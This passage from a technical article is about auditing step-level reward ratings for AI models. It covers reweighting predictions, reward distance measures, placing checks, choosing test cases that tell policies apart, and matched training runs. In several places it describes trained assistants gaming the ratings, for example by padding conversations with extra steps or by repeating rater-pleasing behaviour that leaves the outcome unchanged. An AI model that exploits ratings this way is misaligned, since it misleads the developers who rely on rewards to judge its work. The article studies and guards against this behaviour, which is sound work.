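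The sampled responses can also predict how behaviour will shift. Let $\Psi$ be any feature that the auditor can measure, such as the number of steps, and let $w$ be the factor by which the step scores raise each response's weight. Yi and Song prove for their own training weights that the average of $\Psi$ changes by

$$\Delta\Psi = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\Psi)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The same identity holds for any positive weights, including $w = \exp(\lambda S/\beta)$ for reference responses with equal outcomes. If four such responses have 3, 4, 5 and 8 steps, and each step is worth 0.4 points, the weighting raises the average from 5 steps to about 7.5.

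This prediction is fragile because one conversation, the eight-step response, carries 87% of the total weight. If the reference model could also write a twelve-step response, the true shift might be much larger. Responses from the trained model help because they show what the assistant does after training has made long conversations more common.

### What reward distances can and can't replace

A single number for the difference between two rewards would be convenient. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Their measure, EPIC, first converts each reward into a standard form:

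$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are states drawn at random from the same distribution, and $A$ is a random action. If two rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, every term involving the potential cancels, so their standard forms are identical. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

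The formula is hard to apply to text because it needs rewards for jumps between randomly chosen states, such as from a half-finished hotel search to the middle of a maths lesson. A step scorer will return numbers for such jumps, but it hasn't been trained to score them.

How the auditor treats endings matters more. For text without tools, any reward on the steps that can occur, including the outcome reward, is a difference of potentials. A measure that ignored all such differences would therefore treat a reward for right answers and a reward for wrong ones as the same. To avoid this, the auditor must give every ending the same potential. The comparison then depends only on each response's total reward, which the auditor can calculate directly.

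STARC, by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. These distances also remove shaping, then rescale the rewards to a standard size before comparing them. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. But it depends on how the environment responds to each action, and nobody knows how likely each user reply is.

Average distances can also miss the most important change, which is a change in the optimal response. Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses are right and earn 1, and the other 500 are wrong and earn 0. If the step scores raise one wrong response to 1.05 and leave the rest unchanged, the old and new rewards still have a correlation of about 0.998, but the optimal response is now wrong. Distances can help compare versions of a rating scheme, but the auditor still has to look at the responses with the highest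 totals.

### How often to check steps independently

An auditor may also want to know whether highly rated turns actually lead to better outcomes. This becomes harder the earlier the turn is, because later events obscure its effect. Emadi calculates how many steps before the end a step can be if outcomes alone are to show whether it was good. Roughly, the limit is

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

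Here $n$ is the number of independent outcomes, and $\Delta^2$ measures how much the situation immediately after the step differs between a good and a bad version of that step. $\eta$, which is between 0 and 1, is the largest share of that difference that each later step can preserve.

For example, suppose a conversation is either on track or off track and has an 8% chance of switching between the two at each turn. Emadi's formula for this case gives $\eta = (1 - 2 \times 0.08)^2$, or about 0.7. With $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 667 independent outcomes, the limit is about 14 turns. Doubling the number of outcomes would extend the limit by only about two turns.

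A 30-turn conversation therefore needs at least two intermediate checks. Emadi proves that even spacing is best when every step obscures the same amount, so the checks should go at turns 10 and 20. An independent reviewer could judge at each check whether the assistant has the right dates, budget and permissions. The auditor can then compare the ratings of turns 1 to 10 with the first check instead of with an itinerary that arrives 20 turns later.

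Steps can also differ in how much they obscure. A user's free-form reply might have an $\eta$ of 0.5, while a routine tool call might have one of 0.95. Emadi's rule for such cases is to add up $\ln(1/\eta)$ from the last check and place the next one as late as possible before the sum exceeds $\ln(n\Delta^2)$, which is 4.9 in this example. The sum nearly reaches this limit after seven free-form replies or about 95 tool calls. Checks should therefore be closer together where free-form replies are more frequent.

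These numbers are illustrative, because $\eta$ for real assistant conversations is unknown. The auditor could estimate it by restarting conversations from different points and measuring how much their next states overlap. The limit is also optimistic for an audit with varied prompts, since 667 outcomes help only if they all bear on the same question, such as whether asking about the budget early is a good idea. The limit is also only a minimum, so the audit may need more checks.

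### Choosing cases that tell policies apart

In the second part of the audit, the auditor trains models and compares their behaviour. Ordinary test conversations may be poor evidence of how the models differ, because quite different policies can behave the same way in them. For example, a developer might want an assistant that asks before reading email unless the user has already agreed. The table compares this policy with three faulty ones.

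| Case | Wanted policy | Always asks | Never asks | Asks only if the user says "private" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consent, user says "private" | Asks | Asks | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| No consent, user doesn't say it | Asks | Asks | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
| Consent given, user says "private" | Doesn't ask | Asks | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| Consent given, user doesn't say it | Doesn't ask | Asks | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |

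If every test is like the first row, three of the policies look identical, even after a million tests. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule. A set of tests can establish whether a policy on a given list has some property if and only if each policy with the property responds differently from each policy without it on at least one test. If the set fails this condition, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

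To find the smallest adequate set, the auditor makes a list for each faulty policy of the cases where it differs from the wanted one, then chooses the fewest cases that include at least one from every list. In the table, the second and fourth rows are enough together, but no single row is.

Luo and colleagues applied this to seven artificial policies for answering logic questions. All seven gave the same answers to the original questions. The full design had 36 combinations of question version, answer labels and method of reading the answer, but two well-chosen combinations were enough to identify the ideal policy. The distinction also mattered for real language models. In one set of tests, they answered 62% of the original questions correctly, but the share fell to 32% when they also had to change their answer after an edit that should have changed it and keep it after one that shouldn't.

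The smallest set may miss unwanted policies that are not on the list. For example, an assistant that follows the wanted policy on weekdays but never asks at weekends would pass both chosen rows if the tests ran on a weekday. Assistant tasks allow many more unexpected policies than short logic questions do, so an auditor should use many varied cases of each type.

Wu and colleagues add a margin for models that don't follow any candidate policy exactly. Let the distance between two policies be the average difference in their action probabilities over the test cases, using the total variation distance from their tool-selection experiment. Suppose that every pair of candidates is at least $\Delta$ apart, and the trained model is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. If each measured distance is off by at most $\zeta$, the auditor is sure to identify the right candidate as the nearest whenever

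$$\Delta > 2\varepsilon + 2\zeta$$

This follows from the triangle inequality. The model's measured distance to the right candidate is at most $\varepsilon + \zeta$, and its measured distance to any other is at least $\Delta - \varepsilon - \zeta$.

If the four cases in the table have equal weight, every pair of policies is at least 0.5 apart. An assistant that follows the wanted policy in 85% of its replies to each case is 0.15 away from it. With measurement errors of up to 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.4, so the auditor can safely identify the policy. An auditor who used only the second and fourth rows could still recognise the wanted policy, but couldn't tell the assistant that never asks from the one that reacts to the word "private".

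To find such cases, Wu and colleagues searched 200,000 generated tasks for points where at least two candidates disagreed noticeably, and fixed the final set before testing any trained model. They caution that this selection doesn't guarantee the margin, because a point where two candidates disagree may not separate the others.

Their results also depended on which candidate policies they included. They tested a policy that looks two calls ahead, which falls between the short-sighted policy and the optimal one. It was the nearest candidate at credit discounts of 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.90, three of the five runs were closest to the optimal policy and two to the two-call policy, so Wu and colleagues left that result unresolved. An audit that included only the two extremes could not have shown that some runs were closest to the two-call policy.

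### Matched training runs

With the cases fixed, the developer trains models that differ only in how the reward uses the ratings.

| Run | Step rewards added to the outcome reward | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | None | The behaviour without ratings |
| Difference form | The ratings, with their total deducted at the end | Effects on learning when all totals are equal |
| Ratings | The ratings as the trainer intends to use them | The effect of unequal totals |
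| Shuffled ratings | The same ratings, moved at random to other steps | Effects that don't depend on what the raters said |

If the model trained on ratings behaves differently from the outcome-only model on the frozen cases, but the difference-form model doesn't, the ratings probably changed the optimum. If both differ from the outcome-only model in the same way, the cause is probably the learning process. The comparison works only if the software credits steps separately. If every token gets the same credit from the response's total reward, the difference-form run just repeats the outcome-only run.

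The right way to shuffle ratings depends on what the auditor wants to test. Moving ratings between steps removes the raters' judgement of individual steps but keeps the incentive for length. If steps earn an average of 0.4 points, each extra step still adds 0.4 on average after the shuffle. If the shuffled run produces the same long conversations as the run with real ratings, the content of the ratings wasn't responsible. To remove the incentive for length as well, the auditor can shuffle the total scores between responses to the same prompt.

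In a related comparison, Wang and colleagues divide the outcome among the turns in random proportions. Each conversation's total stays the same, so the comparison tests whether it matters which turns get the credit. Like the placebo runs in the study of the household agents, it guards against crediting the ratings with a gain that random numbers would also have produced.

Everything else should be the same in all the runs. When Wu and colleagues compared their outcome-preserving reward with the outcome reward, they matched the starting weights, training length, random seeds and test tasks. They trained each model five times and reported the final version from every run, which prevented them from selecting the best result. Average task scores for runs with the same reward had a standard deviation of about 0.009, far less than the gap between the outcome-preserving and one-step rewards. For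 an assistant, doing each of the four runs five times would take 20 training runs. A developer might do this with a small model first, although a larger model could learn to exploit the ratings in ways the small one did not.

The comparison should also use the same surrounding software for each model. Prasad and colleagues reported 58% fewer false claims from a system trained with their method, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction. The rest came from a monitor that prompted the model to correct itself, and from placing the corrections in the text where the model could see them. An audit that compared complete systems could wrongly attribute all 58 points to training.

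### How much a clean result would establish

Ratings pass the audit if extra steps have no measurable effect on the totals and the model trained on the ratings behaves like the outcome-only model on every frozen case. Passing would not show that the ratings are any good, because a rater who gives every turn a zero would pass both parts. It also would not show that the assistant behaves acceptably, because the outcome judges may not see what it did along the way, such as reading private email.

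The result would also apply only to the recorded settings. In the invented audit, halving $\beta$ would raise the factor for five extra steps from 55 to about 3,000, so a slope too small to detect at one setting could matter at another. New raters, new tools or a different way of combining the scores would require repeating at least the first part of the audit.

Rare behaviour is the hardest to rule out. Suppose the reference model thanks the user repeatedly in one of every 10,000 responses, and raters like this enough to add 5 points to the total, though it doesn't affect the outcome. A sample of 1,600 independent reference responses would have only about a 15% chance of including an example. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the step scores multiply the behaviour's odds by about 22,000, so it would appear in roughly 69% of the optimal policy's responses. An auditor can reduce this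 risk by searching for responses with unusually high totals, for example by training a separate model to maximise the ratings alone and having people read its responses.
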